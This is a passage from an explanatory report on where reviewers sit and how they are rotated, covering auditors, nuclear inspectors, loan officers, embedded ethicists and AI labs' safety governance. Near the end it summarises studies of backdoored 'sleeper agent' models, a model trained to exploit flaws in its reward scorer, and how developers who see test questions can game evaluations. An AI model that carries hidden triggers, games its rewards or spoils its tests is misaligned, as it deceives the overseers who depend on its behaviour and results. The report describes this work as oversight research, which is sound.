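| Lead or reviewing partner, US listed company | 5 years, then 5 away | The audit firm's files and staff, and often a period of shadowing |
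| Main partner, EU listed company, bank or insurer | 7 years, then 3 away | The firm's files and staff, or its past reports if the firm changes too |

### How the nuclear limit went from three years to ten

When the NRC began its resident inspector programme in 1978, it limited postings to three years because Congress worried that inspectors in frequent contact with plant staff would lose their objectivity. Callan, the NRC's executive director for operations, reports in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (1997) that high inflation and mortgage rates made moving house expensive, many inspectors left, and the agency extended the limit to five years in 1981. It later estimated that relocating cost an inspector about $7,700 on average. In 1997 it planned a seven-year trial, mainly because suspending the five-year rule for two years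 would save $1.75 million.

The commissioners' most recent extension, from seven years to ten, also had a practical reason. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records that they raised the limit because the agency was struggling to fill the posts. Hanson (2025), one of the commissioners, explained in his vote that having to move at least every seven years made it hard to recruit and keep inspectors. The commissioners asked for a later assessment of how the change affected recruitment and retention, but not of how it affected inspectors' judgement.

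Callan wrote that the five-year limit appeared to have helped inspectors stay objective, and that a newcomer gave the agency a fresh "set of eyes". But his figures were about experience and staff losses. In November 1997 ordinary resident inspectors had been at their current site for an average of 1.4 years, and senior ones for 2.1. The average would have been about 2.5 if everyone had stayed the full five years and arrivals had been evenly spread, so many inspectors were probably leaving well before the limit. In the fiscal year ending September 1997, 39 inspectors, or 22%, left the programme, and the agency often sent new recruits to plants within six months of hiring them, before they had finished qualifying.

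GAO told the NRC in 1983 that there were better ways to preserve objectivity than forcing every inspector to move after a set time. A more recent NRC comparison found that none of the other agencies it looked at was concerned about its employees' objectivity, and that the most similar one, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, had dropped its tour limits. These agencies may not have looked for a problem, so their lack of concern is weak evidence that none exists.

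The NRC also uses safeguards that do not require anyone to move. Under its *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, each resident inspector spends at least a week a year inspecting another site. Managers watch their inspectors at work at least once a year, if practicable, and record in each inspector's annual appraisal whether the inspector is objective. The agency defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism, so an inspector who has fallen out with the plant's managers does not count as objective either.

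A bank would not need many of these compromises. Most of the pressure for longer postings came from the cost of moving families, and a risk manager who changes desks in the same building does not have to move house. The bank would still lose the risk manager's knowledge of the old desk.

### When auditors change partners

The best American evidence on that loss comes from a study of audit partners, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021). It used data that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, collects from audit firms. According to CPA Practice Advisor, the sample covered 3,300 clients of the six largest firms and 2,385 mandatory partner changes between 2008 and 2014. On average, the study found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little evidence that a new partner improved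 them.

After a compulsory change of partner, however, the audit took more hours and the firm charged a lower fee. Both effects reversed as the new partner's tenure lengthened. Audit firms therefore seem to bear much of the cost of the new partner's learning. They also have the next partner shadow the current one before the handover, which may be one reason quality did not drop.

Time limits may still be useful despite this finding. Lead partners had to leave after five years, so the data cannot show what a partner would do in the eighth. If sympathy takes longer than five years to build up, the rule may have prevented it. A partner who knows that a successor will read the files may also work carefully throughout, in which case the rule would keep quality steady.

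A study from China gives some support to that last possibility. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, used unusual data on audit adjustments, which are corrections an auditor makes to a company's draft accounts before publication. These corrections were significantly more frequent in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. A fresh look can explain the new partner's extra corrections, but the departing partner already knew the client. Lennox and colleagues attribute part of the benefit of rotation to a "peer review effect", meaning that partners expect a colleague to check their work.

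A newcomer may also ask for corrections that someone who knew the company would consider unnecessary, so the first-year increase is harder to interpret than the last-year one. The extra care came around the handover, so these results are less informative about the middle of a partner's term.

Other Chinese evidence suggests that the benefit of rotation depends on what other checks exist. Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, followed 273 listed companies and found better audits in the three years after a compulsory change of partner. The improvement was greatest in provinces with less developed legal systems and many competing audit firms, and did not appear in provinces with more developed legal systems. Rotation may therefore have added little in the American sample because lawsuits and inspections already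 gave partners reasons to be careful.

Letting people return can undo some of the gain from rotation. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* examined Chinese partners who resumed work for an old client after the mandatory two-year break, and reports that they tended to treat these clients more favourably, judging by how often they qualified their opinion of the accounts. Partners may choose to return to the clients they get on with best, so the result may not mean that the break failed. Still, if a bank moves risk managers back and forth between two desks, they may stay attached to both.

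### Loan officers who expect a successor

Bank loan officers have a job closer to that of an embedded risk manager, because they know their borrowers personally and report on them to the bank. An officer who reports that a borrower is in trouble also reveals that the original loan may have been a mistake. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008 draft of a study published in 2010) examined the internal reports of a commercial bank that routinely reassigned officers to different borrowers. When officers expected to be replaced, their reports were more accurate and contained more bad news about whether borrowers would repay.

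Hertzberg and colleagues argue that this happens because an officer's career suffers more when a successor exposes bad news than when the officer reports it first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer loses 2 appraisal points for admitting a problem and 10 if someone else exposes it. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the average loss from hiding the problem is 1 point, so the officer stays silent. If a successor is about to take over the file and the chance rises to 60%, the average loss rises to 6 points, so the officer does better to report the problem.

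Risk managers who have let a desk exceed its limits also have something to hide. Short postings give them less reason to object to positions that rarely lose money, since a loss may come after they have left. Having a successor review those positions in the first month, whether or not they have lost money, partly restores that reason.

Rotation works only if the successor can verify what the predecessor knew. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) studies loans that one officer grants and another has to manage after a compulsory rotation. The bank can tell whether the first officer lent badly or the second neglected the loan if the information about the borrower is documented, but not if it is an impression of the borrower's character. When the bank cannot tell, both officers have less reason to make an effort, and rotation can make performance worse.

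A bank's systems record a trading desk's positions and limit breaches, so a successor can show that a risk manager overlooked them. The systems do not record that a trader had become evasive about a particular position. Rotation is therefore likely to make risk managers more honest about the recorded facts, but also to lose much of what else they know unless the bank makes them write down their doubts at the time. These notes would also help a successor understand the desk.

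A bank could get some of the effect of rotation without long-term moves. American bank supervisors encourage banks to have staff in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks' leave each year, so that a colleague does their work and may notice a fraud. Whoever covers for a risk manager could use those two weeks to re-examine a sample of the manager's approvals.

### What a newcomer does not know

Estimates of the benefits of rotating occasional inspectors, such as the roughly 100 recalls a year it might prevent at medical device plants, do not easily apply to risk staff who work beside a team every day, because rotating them loses more local knowledge. Much of that knowledge is in relationships, like those Bank E's chief credit officer relied on, and a successor has to earn the traders' trust again before they will mention an idea early.

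Two of the large trading losses also involved people who were new to the job. One was the first chief risk officer of JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, and the other was the head of the desk team at Credit Suisse, who had held the post for little more than a year when Archegos defaulted. A five-year limit would not have applied to either. The Credit Suisse manager had a long relationship with the client, but from an earlier sales job, so a limit meant to catch that would have to count all the years a person has dealt with a client, in any role.

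### An illustration of the best length of stay

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer who has been with a team for *t* years can see a share 1 − 0.6e^(−t) of its problems. A newcomer sees 40% of them, and someone who has been there for a year sees 78%. Suppose also that reviewers report a share e^(−0.1t) of the problems they see, which starts at 100% and falls by about a tenth each year as their sympathy for the team grows. The share of all problems that reach the organisation is the product of these two shares.

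Averaged over a posting of *T* years, with a new reviewer then starting from the beginning, this product is

[10(1 − e^(−0.1T)) − 0.545(1 − e^(−1.1T))] ÷ T.

| Length of stay | Share of problems reported | Share if willingness to report falls twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 2.25 years | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 3.5 years | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 5 years | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 7 years | 0.64 | 0.47 |
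| 10 years | 0.58 | 0.38 |

The average peaks at about 0.69 for a stay of roughly 3.5 years. Any stay between 2.5 and 5 years comes within about 0.013 of that peak, or roughly one problem in a hundred. If willingness to report falls twice as fast, the best stay is about 2.25 years, and a bank that kept its 3.5-year limit would miss only about two more problems in every hundred. If reviewers instead learn half as fast and their willingness falls at the original rate, the best stay is 4.5 years.

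A very long posting is riskier. If reviewers never become less willing to report, longer postings are always better, and they report 94% of problems in a ten-year posting against 83% in one of 3.5 years. If willingness falls at the faster rate, they report only 38% in ten years. The audit partner study found no decline within five years, which favours longer postings if the same is true of risk staff. The medical device study favours shorter ones, since recalls became more likely by an investigator's second visit.

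The handover may matter more than the tenure limit. Suppose a good overlap with the predecessor lets a newcomer see 70% of problems at the start instead of 40%. With a 3.5-year posting, the average share of problems reported rises from 0.69 to 0.77, a much larger gain than the bank could get by adjusting the limit within the range where it makes little difference. The best posting length also falls to about two years, because each change of staff now causes a smaller drop in the share of problems seen.

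Nobody has measured either rate for risk staff. The studies of auditors and inspectors count visits or yearly audits, not years of daily contact. The formula also leaves out the extra care reviewers take when they expect a successor, which would favour more frequent changes, and the time newcomers need to gain influence, which would favour fewer. A bank could estimate the first rate by asking new and long-serving risk managers to find errors planted in a desk's reports. To estimate the second, it would need to know which problems they saw but did not report, and a successor's review of old files is probably the best way to find out.

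### Secondment and the hope of a job

Rotation replaces the person in a permanent post, so the team always has a reviewer beside it. Secondment sends someone from their home unit to work elsewhere for a time, and the host team may get no replacement when they return. For example, a central risk unit could send an analyst to a trading desk for six months, then have them review that desk's trades once they are back in the central unit. On the invented learning curve, six months would raise the share of problems the analyst can see from 40% to 64%.

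The home unit keeps this knowledge when the posting ends, which is an advantage over moving people from desk to desk. But the knowledge goes out of date as the desk changes its trades, so the unit would have to repeat the posting or keep the analyst in touch with the desk. If nobody takes over from the analyst at the desk, nobody will check the analyst's work, and the secondment will lose the effect that made the loan officers more honest.

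What the person does during the posting also matters. An analyst who helps to design trades will later have to judge his or her own work. Under the accountants' ethics code, an audit firm may lend staff to a client only for a short time, and the staff may not take on management responsibilities. The code also suggests that they should not later audit anything they worked on. A bank could likewise have returning analysts explain the desk's business to colleagues but leave the review of trades they worked on to someone else.

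Trading desks usually pay more than risk functions, so a reviewer may also hope to join the host team, and then has a reason to be agreeable well before any offer. Suppose the desk pays $50,000 a year more, and the reviewer believes that one stubborn refusal would cut the chance of an offer from 40% to 20%. The refusal then costs the reviewer an expected $10,000 a year. Having the home unit write the appraisal and set the bonus would not remove this cost, because the job offer would come from the desk.

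A time limit can make the problem worse. Reviewers on a fixed posting know when they will need their next job, and the host's managers know their work better than anyone else outside the reviewers' own unit. The hope of a job could instead make some reviewers stricter, if they expect a manager to hire whoever finds the most serious faults. A manager who wants a cautious colleague might do that, but one who wants quick approvals would not, and reviewers have to guess which kind of manager they have.

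Bank supervisors have rules for the more obvious cases. American law bars a senior examiner of a bank from taking a job there for a year after leaving the agency. The FDIC also has a process for reviewing the old working papers of lead examiners who go to work for a bank they examined in the previous 18 months, though GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2020) found that the agency had not fully implemented it. Like a successor's check, such a review might deter an examiner who expects it. But it comes after the examiner has left, and it cannot easily reveal questions that the examiner chose not to ask.

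A firm that lends risk staff to its own trading desks usually has no such rule, and a total ban on moves would deprive it of people who understand the business better because they have worked on both sides. It could instead guarantee the reviewer a job to return to, require immediate disclosure of any talk of a transfer, and have someone else take over the reviewer's decisions about that desk from that day. It could also impose a waiting period before the reviewer joins the desk. These measures are easier to apply inside one firm than between a supervisor and a bank, because the same employer controls both jobs.

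## What happened when ethicists joined technology teams

Universities and technology companies have tried similar arrangements with ethics staff. An embedded ethicist is an ethicist or social scientist who belongs to a technology development team. In some university projects a separate grant pays for the post, so the ethicist resembles a risk analyst on secondment. In companies, ethics staff have the same employer as the engineers they advise. Neither group can usually stop a project, so their experience shows how much they can achieve through close contact and persuasion alone.

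### How an ethicist joins a project

*An embedded ethics approach for AI development* (McLennan, Fiske and colleagues, 2020) proposed placing ethicists in AI development teams, and *Embedded ethics* (McLennan, Fiske and colleagues, 2022) set out a fuller version for medicine. By then public bodies and companies had issued at least 84 sets of ethical principles or guidelines for AI, but few developers had the training to apply them. Ethics committees often first assessed a medical AI product when it reached clinical trials. Like a risk manager who hears of a trade after the purchase, they could then object only to what already existed, because engineers had already made much of the design.

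An embedded ethicist joins earlier and goes through roughly these steps:

1. At the planning stage, the ethicist learns the basics of the technology and the medical field. The team agrees on the ethicist's role, on who makes decisions and on how to settle disagreements.
2. The ethicist attends the team's regular meetings and, where possible, works in the same building.
3. The ethicist observes and interviews the engineers, and also talks to people outside the team, such as patients and nurses.
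4. On finding a problem, the ethicist explains it to the team, makes clear which ethical position the analysis rests on and offers several defensible ways to deal with it.
5. The team agrees on a change, checks later whether it worked and publishes the limitations that remain.

McLennan and colleagues do not think it is enough for engineers to call an ethicist when they notice a problem, because they may overlook some problems. Embedding an ethicist therefore takes a lot of time. Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues (2024), in *Embedded Ethics in Practice*, recommend at least one full-time post for the whole project, and acknowledge that many projects cannot afford it.

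### A care robot in Munich

The Geriatronics Initiative, a research group at the Technical University of Munich, began work in 2018 on robots for the care of older people. Its main project is GARMI, a humanoid robot for emergency help, diagnosis, telemedicine and rehabilitation. *Putting Embedded Ethics and Social Science into practice* (Breuer, Witz and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team of ethicists, social scientists and legal scholars began working with the group in 2020, when the engineers were still building their first prototype, and continued for more than four years.

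A separate grant from the Bavarian Institute for Digital Transformation paid each discipline's department directly, so the ethics team did not depend on the robot group for money. The grant also paid for two of the robot group's own researchers, who helped the ethicists get to know their colleagues. The ethics team met every week, joined the engineers' planning meetings, interviewed them and visited the laboratory after pandemic restrictions eased.

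The social scientists soon criticised the sessions in which the engineers consulted nurses. The engineers showed videos of their research, stressed that nobody needed to fear the robot and had participants operate a robot arm. This might make nurses more willing to accept the robot, but it taught the engineers little about nursing. The social scientists arranged a workshop in which three robotics researchers and three nursing experts built LEGO models while discussing what care robots should be like.

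The clearest change to the design came from a discussion about blame. If the robot's arm struck a patient, the nurse might say it moved without warning, while the programmer might suspect the nurse gave it the wrong command. The ethicists had treated responsibility mainly as a philosophical concept, but the legal scholars raised the more immediate problem of who would have to answer for such an accident. An investigator would need stored data to reconstruct it, so the engineers proposed a data recorder. After focus groups with care workers and members of the public, the team decided that people without technical training should also be able to understand the recording, so it added a tool that displays the data visually. It also kept the amount of stored data small.

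The engineers might have thought of a recorder anyway, since aircraft have carried them for decades. The ethics team got the group discussing accountability and made the recording useful to nurses and patients as well as technicians. Its focus groups were less useful to the engineers, because members of the public kept turning from the robot's actual functions to superintelligence and to machines replacing nurses altogether. Breuer and colleagues do not report whether the recorder has helped anyone investigate an accident, and they describe no dispute over whether to build the robot at all.

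### What changed in seven medical projects

The robot is one of seven healthcare AI projects in which the Munich researchers and their partners have used the method since 2019. Willem and colleagues describe all seven.

| Project | What the team worked on | Main result of the ethics work |
|---|---|---|
| Geriatronics | Care robots | Data recorder with a visual display |
| METHAD | Software that advises on moral dilemmas in hospitals | Quality of life after treatment added to the factors the software considers |
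| DR-AI | Diagnostic tools for skin disease and radiology | A published summary of a model's intended uses and limits |
| NEUROTECH | Brain implants and other treatments for memory loss, depression and pain | A call for plans for what happens to implants when a trial ends |
| MedAIcine | AI that reads medical images | Evidence that chest X-ray models served older women worst |
| BIOMAP | Biological markers for two skin diseases | Interviews and a literature review to inform policy recommendations |
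| INTERVENE | Genetic risk scores | Advice and research on ethical issues |

Only the first two results changed the product itself. The others were mainly documents, findings or advice, which may still have influenced the engineers. METHAD is also an unusual test of embedding, because its ethicist was one of the four people who built the software. The ethicist could shape the design directly, but was then not in a good position to review it.

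The X-ray result shows what a specialist can find by asking for a different comparison. In an invented example, a model detects 90% of disease cases in young men, 88% in young women, 86% in older men and 76% in older women, with the same number of cases in each group. Engineers would see a gap of 6 percentage points between men and women, and 8 between young and old. They would find the 14-point gap between young men and older women only if they combined sex and age.

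### Earlier placements in laboratories

Social scientists had worked in laboratories long before the Munich projects. Erik Fisher, who studies the governance of science, developed socio-technical integration research, a method that places a social scientist or humanities scholar in a laboratory, typically for weeks or months. The visitor regularly asks researchers a set of questions about a decision they are making, such as what alternatives they have. For instance, a chemist explaining the choice of a solvent may realise that a less toxic one would work.

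Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026) report in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* that studies of these placements have recorded changes in what researchers considered and did. Some changes appeared even after short visits. However, the visitor usually both asks the questions and records the changes, so the visitor's enthusiasm for the method could influence the results. Smolka and Fisher (2024) add in *Testing Reflexive Practitioner Dialogues* that such methods depend on cooperation between disciplines and are vulnerable to anything that hinders it.

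Paul Rabinow, an anthropologist at the University of California, Berkeley, had a more ambitious aim for the ethics work he led from 2006 at SynBERC, an American research centre for synthetic biology (the design of new biological parts and organisms). He wanted anthropologists, ethicists and biologists to investigate together what the science was for and how it could help people flourish, rather than to act as a watchdog himself. The collaboration broke down, and others took over the work. In their 2012 book *Designing Human Practices*, Rabinow and his colleague Gaymon Bennett describe it as an experiment that ended in rejection. Breuer and colleagues cite the book as an example of scientists' lack of interest in such work. Rabinow and Bennett were parties to the conflict, so their book is not a neutral account of why the collaboration failed.

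Fisher's visitors asked researchers about choices they already had to make, while Rabinow asked biologists to reconsider the purpose of their work. This may help explain why laboratories found Fisher's visitors easier to accept. But acceptance is a poor measure of an ethicist's value, because people also welcome reviewers who never ask anything difficult.

### Ethics staff inside technology companies

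Companies have to decide where ethics staff belong, much as banks do with risk staff. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed 17 people who worked on ethics at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees. Most were team leaders or senior staff with some formal responsibility for ethics. Their companies were often unsure whether ethics staff should report to an inward-looking executive, such as the chief technical officer, or one who dealt more with the outside world, such as the chief lawyer.

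Metcalf and colleagues found that the industry's usual beliefs also shaped the ethics work. Companies tended to assume that talented engineers could judge ethical questions themselves, that these questions had technical solutions and that the market limited what was possible. Ethics staff who wanted engineers' cooperation therefore offered them familiar tools such as checklists and software. Engineers could then complete the checklist and consider the ethics work done. A senior research leader said that people would ignore a process they saw as a useless obstacle "because they don't have to".

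For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom had worked on ethics or responsible AI. Product teams usually reacted kindly to these ethics workers but did not give them time or money as a result. Product managers controlled both and had launch dates to meet. Reviewers who joined early could influence a product's direction, but those who joined after the engineers had trained a model could often suggest only changes that would delay the launch.

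The staff had no formal authority, so they relied on persuasion. One found out who had the most influence on a team and made sure that person attended the presentation. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product. A third tried to message engineers often enough to make progress without annoying them. The staff worked most closely with teams that cared about ethics and sometimes gave up on the others, and a risk manager who did the same would spend the most time with the most careful traders.

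The staff also had to make their case in the company's terms. An intern at a company that made its money from users' attention had to look for evidence that it would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by limiting it, but never saw strong enough evidence. The feature's revenue was easy to measure, while the harm was a prediction, so uncertainty favoured leaving the feature unchanged.

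Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships ethicists relied on to persuade colleagues. The same intern's team had three bosses in three months. Several AI companies have since disbanded or merged ethics and safety teams.

Objecting could also damage a career. One interviewee left a previous employer, where he had started the ethics work, because he expected to be the one to discover a serious problem just before a launch and then have to blow the whistle without protection. Another said it was risky to call loudly for a slowdown because the company's process had no place for such objections. Staff from marginalised groups often felt this pressure more strongly. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines.

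Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined to take part because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The sample may therefore overrepresent people with complaints, or underrepresent those with the most to lose by talking. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of a team for AI ethics or responsible AI at their company, which suggests that ethics staff may reach few teams.

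A few interviewees worked under a more formal system, in which every product went through an impact assessment at the start of development and a committee had to approve sensitive uses. Most who described this system approved of it. They also thought that even a simple checklist could help by alerting an expert, who could then start a proper discussion.

### Objections and replies

Critics say that a company can advertise its ethicist to make a project look responsible without changing it, which they call "ethics washing". McLennan and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They want to keep the ethicist's work separate from efforts to make a product acceptable or marketable, and they urge teams to publish the issues they found, their reasoning and any remaining disagreements. They also expect that regulation or certification will sometimes be necessary. Publication would make ethics washing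 harder, but embedded ethicists also have to respect trade secrets, and a company could use that duty to keep the most important disagreement private.

Another complaint is that ethicists become assistants to the people they should question. Breuer and colleagues cite reports of social scientists whose host laboratories pressed them to produce material for grants or to support commercialisation. Some avoided raising problems because doing so might harm their own research, and called the relationship "deceptive". Embedded ethicists therefore have a reason to stay quiet even when the laboratory pays none of their salary, because their research depends on access to it.

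The Munich team deliberately accepted some supporting roles. At a trade fair in 2022 it ran the only stall on social and ethical matters, although this made its members the representatives of ethics in general. The team argues that small joint projects built the trust it needed for more demanding work later, including the study that led to the data recorder. That is plausible, but its separate grant also made it easier to criticise the robot group. An ethicist whose contract the engineers could end might build the same trust but never risk it by criticising them.

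Embedded ethicists' lack of power is partly deliberate. McLennan and colleagues do not want them to govern development, because they believe open discussion depends on ethicists working as partners. Goethebank's operational risk director likewise acted as an adviser so that staff would report losses. McLennan and colleagues suggest that a team decide in advance how it will resolve disagreements. The lead developer might have the final say, as a doctor does after consulting a hospital ethicist, or the team might share decisions more equally.

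Neither arrangement lets the ethicist stop a project, so someone else needs that power, or good advice may have no effect. In an earlier survey that Ali and colleagues cite, 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

Ethicists may also get so involved in a project that they stop questioning whether it should exist. *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care*, a 2025 review by ethicists in the 4D PICTURE project, favours an embedded role for now but warns that more fundamental questions may go unasked, such as those about the growing influence of large technology companies on health care. An ethicist on a cancer software team can improve how the software explains a treatment. But people outside the team decide whether hospitals should depend on the companies behind such software, and the ethicist may have neither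 the time nor the standing to raise the question.

### How little anyone has measured

None of these studies compares projects that had an embedded ethicist with similar projects that did not, so there is little evidence that the method makes technology safer or fairer. Most accounts come from the ethicists themselves, who are likely to remember designs they changed better than designs they overlooked. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* (2026) notes that the Center for Neurotechnology, an American research centre, included an ethics team in its work for ten years, but this does not show what the team achieved.

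In the focus groups of *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (2026), developers suggested adding bioethicists to research teams. *Implications for Care Relationships in Technology-Supported Stroke Rehabilitation* (2026) reports interviews that ethicists conducted while engineers were building an early prototype of PhysioMio, a wearable device that detects muscle activity. The ethicists wanted the views of patients and physical therapists to influence the design while it could still change.

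The largest recent study, by Lange and colleagues, covers more than 70 ethics workshops at Google between 2019 and 2025, with about 1,000 participants. Teams volunteered for one or two days, acted out the views of users, regulators and others in an imagined future where their product was in use, then wrote down specific commitments. The organisers thought it impractical to keep an ethicist on each team for months, so the workshops involved much less contact than the Munich projects.

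The workshops often went wrong in ways that risk staff would recognise. In one, a senior manager justified decisions already made while junior engineers stayed silent. The organisers had everyone write down their views before speaking, and by the afternoon the juniors were challenging the manager. In another, a facilitator made a technical mistake and several engineers stopped taking part until a colleague with more expertise corrected it. But facilitators with strong technical backgrounds sometimes accepted the engineers' view of a problem too readily. Teams tended to postpone the workshops before a big launch, when a warning would have mattered most.

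Teams seemed more likely to act when they ended by writing down specific commitments. Those that put commitments into their normal planning documents returned to them in later discussions, while general conversations usually had little visible effect. But teams already more serious about ethics may have been more likely to write specific commitments. Lange and colleagues did not follow up every team systematically or measure outcomes formally, and some of them had run the workshops they were studying. They present their conclusions as hypotheses for others to test.

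An embedded ethicist could start by logging every concern, when he or she raised it and what the engineers did about it. The log alone could be misleading. If the engineers accepted all 40 of an ethicist's suggestions, the ethicist might be very persuasive, or might have learned to suggest only what the engineers would accept. An outside reviewer could read the same project documents and list problems separately. Serious problems that only the reviewer listed would suggest that the ethicist had missed them or chosen not to raise them, and an interview after the project might reveal which.

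## Where AI labs have placed their safety staff

An embedded ethicist advises a team but can rarely stop its project. The companies that build the most capable AI models also employ safety reviewers, who judge whether a model or experiment is safe enough to go ahead, and safety researchers, who develop ways to make models safer or to test them. Some people do both jobs, and news reports about "safety teams" seldom distinguish between the two. A researcher embedded with the model builders is in much the same position as any other engineer, but an embedded reviewer faces the pressures of a risk manager on a trading desk.

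### How OpenAI approves a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. It sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind. A model that might reach a threshold goes through these steps:

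1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it.
2. They put the results in a Capabilities Report. If the evidence is unclear, reviewers can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study by outside experts.
3. For a model that crosses a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, the protection against each and the risk that remains.
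4. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of safety leaders from different parts of the company, reads the reports and recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision.
6. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group has less protection than a bank's chief risk officer, who, under the Basel Committee's guidance, should be dismissible only by the board. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year and the leadership may reappoint them, so it can drop an awkward member by not reappointing them. The leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The group commits to keeping its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

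Other rules help the reviewers. OpenAI documents the group's reasoning, and any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for sensitive information, so a chief executive who overruled the group should expect colleagues to find out. Since September 2024, the board committee has had an outside chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and has no longer included chief executive Sam Altman.

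When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, it did not name the group's members, so outsiders cannot judge how senior the reviewers are or whom they work for the rest of the time. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* called the company's safety governance increasingly opaque. It quoted one anonymous former senior employee, who thought that Aleksander Mądry, whom OpenAI had moved to other work, was at one point the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

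### Who decides at the other labs

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives decisions about training and releasing models to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer approves these decisions and receives staff reports of possible breaches. The two share their decisions with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors and has no financial stake in the company. The officer appears to have a veto that OpenAI's advisory group lacks. However, Jared Kaplan, who became the officer in October 2024, was also Anthropic's chief science officer, so he helped to lead the research he was checking.

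The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, when a model reaches one of the framework's danger thresholds. One of the company's governance bodies must find the safety case adequate before general release. The framework lists several that might do so, including a council on responsibility and safety and another on artificial general intelligence, so outsiders cannot tell from the framework which one decided on a particular model.

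Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, research and product teams review the assessment of a model's remaining risk, and reviewers from other disciplines join them as needed. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more testing or requires further safeguards. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published the same month, leaves the final decision to the executives who run its AI governance programme, or to their delegates.

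| Company | Safety staff close to the builders | Safety staff further away | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety teams, which since July 2026 have had the same boss as research | The board's safety committee | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse it |
| Anthropic | Alignment researchers, including an internal stress-testing team | The Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous abilities and in 2025 belonged to the policy division | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
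| Google DeepMind | Responsible AI researchers who moved from Google Research in 2024 | Evaluators outside the model team; Google's central Trust and Safety group | A governance council |
| Meta | Former Responsible AI staff, now in product groups | Reviewers from other disciplines, as needed | A leadership team |
| Microsoft | "Responsible AI champions" in business groups | The Office of Responsible AI; a central red team | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates |

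The companies revise these arrangements often, so some details for the last four may have changed since 2025. The frameworks explain decisions in some detail but leave out the conditions that bank supervisors regard as most important: who appraises a reviewer, whether the reviewer's bonus or shares depend on a successful launch, and how often leaders have overruled a recommendation. A safety reviewer at a fast-growing company may hold shares worth far more than their salary, and would then gain when a model sells well, even if someone outside the model team writes their appraisal.

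### Teams that try to prove their colleagues wrong

Anthropic announced an Alignment Stress-Testing team in January 2024. Its leader, Evan Hubinger, said its job was to attack the company's techniques and evaluations and show by experiment how they could fail. The team works inside the company and knows its methods, but it succeeds by finding faults in them. This is unusual for staff so close to the work they criticize. Risk managers on trading desks, for example, seldom earn praise for stopping a trade.

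The team has published findings that its employer, Anthropic, might not have welcomed. In its first major study, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues, 2024), the team trained models to behave well until a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and then to misbehave. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. In 2025 the team also critiqued Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, and Anthropic published the critique with a review by METR, an outside evaluation group.

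Another experiment bears directly on what reviewers lose through distance. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model with the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the software that scores a model's answers during training. Four teams that did not know the aim then tried to discover it. Three could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and they succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, as a customer would, and failed.

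None of the four teams had trained the model or sat with the people who did. Access to the material separated the successful teams from the fourth, so a lab may be able to give an independent reviewer much of the knowledge that comes with embedding. But four teams and one specially prepared model are little evidence, and nobody has planted the faults that worry reviewers most.

Google has used separation to keep test questions from developers. According to its 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5, evaluators outside the development team run "assurance" tests, and the developers receive the broad findings but not the questions. If a model gave harmful answers to 200 of 1,000 test questions, developers who saw those 200 could correct exactly those answers. The model could then score perfectly when retested on the same questions, even if it still failed on 20% of new ones. An evaluator who discussed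 every question with the developers could therefore spoil the test without becoming sympathetic to them.

All these reviewers still depend on their employer for computing time and permission to publish. A stress-testing team can show that a method fails, but the executives who release the model decide whether the failure justifies a delay.

### Moving safety staff into product and research teams

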